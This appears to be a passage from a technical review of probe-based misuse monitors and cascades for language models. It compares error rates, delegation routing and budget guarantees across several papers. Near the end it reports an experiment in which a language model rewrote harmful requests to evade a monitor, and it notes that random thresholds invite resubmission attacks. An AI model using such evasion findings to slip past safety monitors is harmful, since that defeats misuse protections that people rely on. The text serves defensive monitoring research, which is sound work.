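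The larger model in their main cascade is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the request along with instructions for classifying it. The researchers' weighted average of error rates was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the rolling-window attention probe. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

The paper is inconsistent about the share of requests passed to Flash at the lowest-error setting, giving 8% in its headline comparison and about 3% in an appendix on choosing thresholds. If every request cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and passing on 3% about a thirty-third. The figure of one fiftieth may describe a setting that passes on fewer requests. It could also fit either share if the requests passed on were shorter than average.

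How much the cascade improves accuracy is less certain than how much it saves. Most settings have overlapping confidence intervals, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which favours settings that did well by luck. Their error bars also rest on an approximation that treats the requests passed on as a random sample:

$$E_{\text{cascade}} \approx (1-f)\,E_{\text{probe}} + f\,E_{\text{large}}$$

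For $f = 8\%$, this gives 2.59%, barely better than the probe alone and worse than Flash. A cascade can beat both of its parts only because the probe is unusually likely to misclassify the requests that are passed on. The error bars therefore don't include uncertainty about how well the probe selects those requests.

The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a better second stage than Flash. Used alone, Pro had a slightly higher error, 2.21%, and the cascade with Flash was better than the one with Pro at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

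Kramár and colleagues also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which lets an operator meet an exact budget. They show that the setting with the lowest error never requires this random choice. Fixed thresholds are also safer, because an attacker could resubmit the same request until a random rule let it through.

### Predicting when the larger model will help

The cascades of Google and McKenzie's team send requests to the larger model when the probe is uncertain. But the larger model may be just as likely as the probe to get those wrong, and the probe may be confidently wrong about others. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) train a second probe to predict how much the larger model, which they call the expert, would improve the score.

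For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, they define the delegation value as

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

The delegation value is the probability that the expert assigns to the correct label minus the probability that the first probe assigns to it. If the first probe gives the correct label 0.3 and the expert gives it 0.9, the delegation value is 0.6. It is negative if the expert would make the score worse. The correct label is unknown once the system is deployed, so the second probe learns to predict the delegation value from the activations. When the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system calls the expert and replaces the first probe's score with the expert's.

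Pona and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake that routing by uncertainty can make. For a routine report on a wrist scan, the safety probe correctly gave a low-stakes score of 0.051, but ranking by uncertainty would have called the expert, which wrongly rated the report as high-stakes. The second probe predicted a value of −0.66 and kept the original score. In a conversation about damaging someone's car, the safety probe gave a wrong score with high confidence, so the uncertainty rule did not call the expert. The second probe correctly called it.

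The team tested the method on the four high-stakes datasets that have development texts, using attention probes on Llama-3.2-1B. The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, and the weak one was Llama-3.2-1B itself, which did worse than the probe on average. When the system could call the expert for up to 35% of texts, it beat McKenzie and colleagues' uncertainty rule by 4.0 points of AUROC with the strong expert and 4.4 with the weak one. The corresponding gains in accuracy were 2.8 and 6.6 points.

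With the weak expert, the system stopped at about 35% of texts even when the budget allowed 80%, because further calls made the results worse. A rule that must use its whole budget can't stop early, so if the budget covers every text, it has to accept the weak expert's score each time and ends up with the weak expert's accuracy.

Part of the advantage may come from extra data. The safety probe was trained only on synthetic texts, but the second probe was trained on 1,380 labelled texts from the same datasets as the test. McKenzie and colleagues found that 256 such texts were enough to raise their own probes' AUROC above 0.97. An operator with these labels could use them to improve the safety probe, which none of the routing methods in the comparison does. Improving the probe might reduce the need for an expert more than better routing does.

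### Keeping to a budget

The method also guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the long-run share of texts sent to the expert stays within a set limit. For each candidate threshold, a statistical test checks whether that share could be above the limit. The method then picks the best-performing threshold among those that pass. With a limit of 30%, 90% confidence and about 555 texts for the test, a threshold passes only if it sends at most about 27% of those texts to the expert. In 500 random splits of the data, the chosen thresholds exceeded the limit in 3% to 4% of cases, below the permitted 10%.

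An operator can instead require a minimum accuracy and minimise the number of calls to the expert. With the strong expert and a target of 80%, the method fell short in 5.6% of 500 splits, compared with 43.6% when the threshold was picked only to reach 80% on the calibration texts. However, the method used the expert for 45% of texts on average instead of 21%, and in a third of the splits it found no threshold it could certify.

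Both guarantees assume that future texts come from the same source as the calibration texts. They don't cover users who adapt to the monitor or new kinds of requests, the cases where probes have failed most often.

### Whether a better probe makes a better cascade

Pona and colleagues repeated the experiment with four probe designs, each time using the same design for the safety probe and the second probe. The last two columns of the table show how well the second probe's predictions ranked texts by their true delegation value, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

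| Design | Safety probe's AUROC | Safety probe's accuracy | Ranking, strong expert | Ranking, weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 0.810 | 70.2% | 0.272 | 0.503 |
| Attention | 0.848 | 72.8% | 0.329 | 0.571 |
| Softmax | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.497 | 0.585 |
| Mean, MLP | 0.811 | 69.9% | 0.303 | 0.597 |

The attention probe was the best safety probe, and its cascade was the best or close to the best at most budgets. The lead was clearest with the weak expert, probably because the system then keeps the probe's score for most texts. With a strong expert and a large budget, the expert decides more cases, so the quality of the probe matters less.

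The softmax design ranked texts by delegation value much better with the strong expert but didn't produce a better cascade overall. Delegation value depends on the safety probe's mistakes, so each design has a different target to predict. The softmax safety probe ranked texts as well as the mean-pooled one but was only 58.5% accurate, so its scores were probably shifted towards one class. Such mistakes are easy to predict, so a high ranking figure for delegation value can reflect a badly calibrated safety probe.

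These results suggest that a better safety probe improves the cascade, but the evidence is modest. The attention probe's AUROC lead of 0.038 comes from three training runs and is about twice the variation between them. Both probes also changed together, so we can't tell which one mattered. In all four designs, routing by predicted benefit beat routing by uncertainty over the useful range of budgets, so the choice of routing signal seems to matter more reliably than the choice of probe architecture.

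### Probes that add computation when needed

A cascade can also consist only of probes. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), Oldfield and colleagues extend a linear probe with terms that multiply entries of the activation with each other. With terms up to the second degree, such a polynomial probe has the form

$$f(h) = b + w^\top h + h^\top W h$$

The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The third can respond to two properties occurring together, such as a chemical's name and a request for instructions, even if neither is suspicious alone. Kramár and colleagues compare the design with their own cascade and explain that the system computes the linear score first, then adds higher terms only if the result is unclear.

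For activations with 8,192 entries, a full matrix $W$ has 67 million weights. A sum of 64 squared linear scores, each with its own coefficient, can replace it and has only about 524,000 weights. Even the full matrix would take only about 134 million operations per token, or 0.1% of the compute needed to run Llama-3.3-70B. Skipping it on clear cases therefore saves little compute compared with skipping a language model classifier. The higher terms use the same activations as the linear one, so they can't recover information that is missing there, but a larger classifier that processes the text again might.

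### Probes in use

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and that these probes target cyberattacks. Their published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes raise false alarms or miss attacks in real traffic.

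Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In one experiment, a language model rewrote harmful requests to get past a monitor and still get a harmful answer. It succeeded in 20% of single attempts, and in 26% after AlphaEvolve had improved its instructions. Telling the attacker which earlier attempts had failed was no more effective than starting afresh, so a persistent user can benefit from trying again without learning anything about the monitor. The researchers see probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users, which could include suspending an account after repeated flags.

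Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic were more cautious in 2025. They wrote that their probes would need testing against adaptive attackers before any real-world deployment, and warned that a cascade may create new vulnerabilities.
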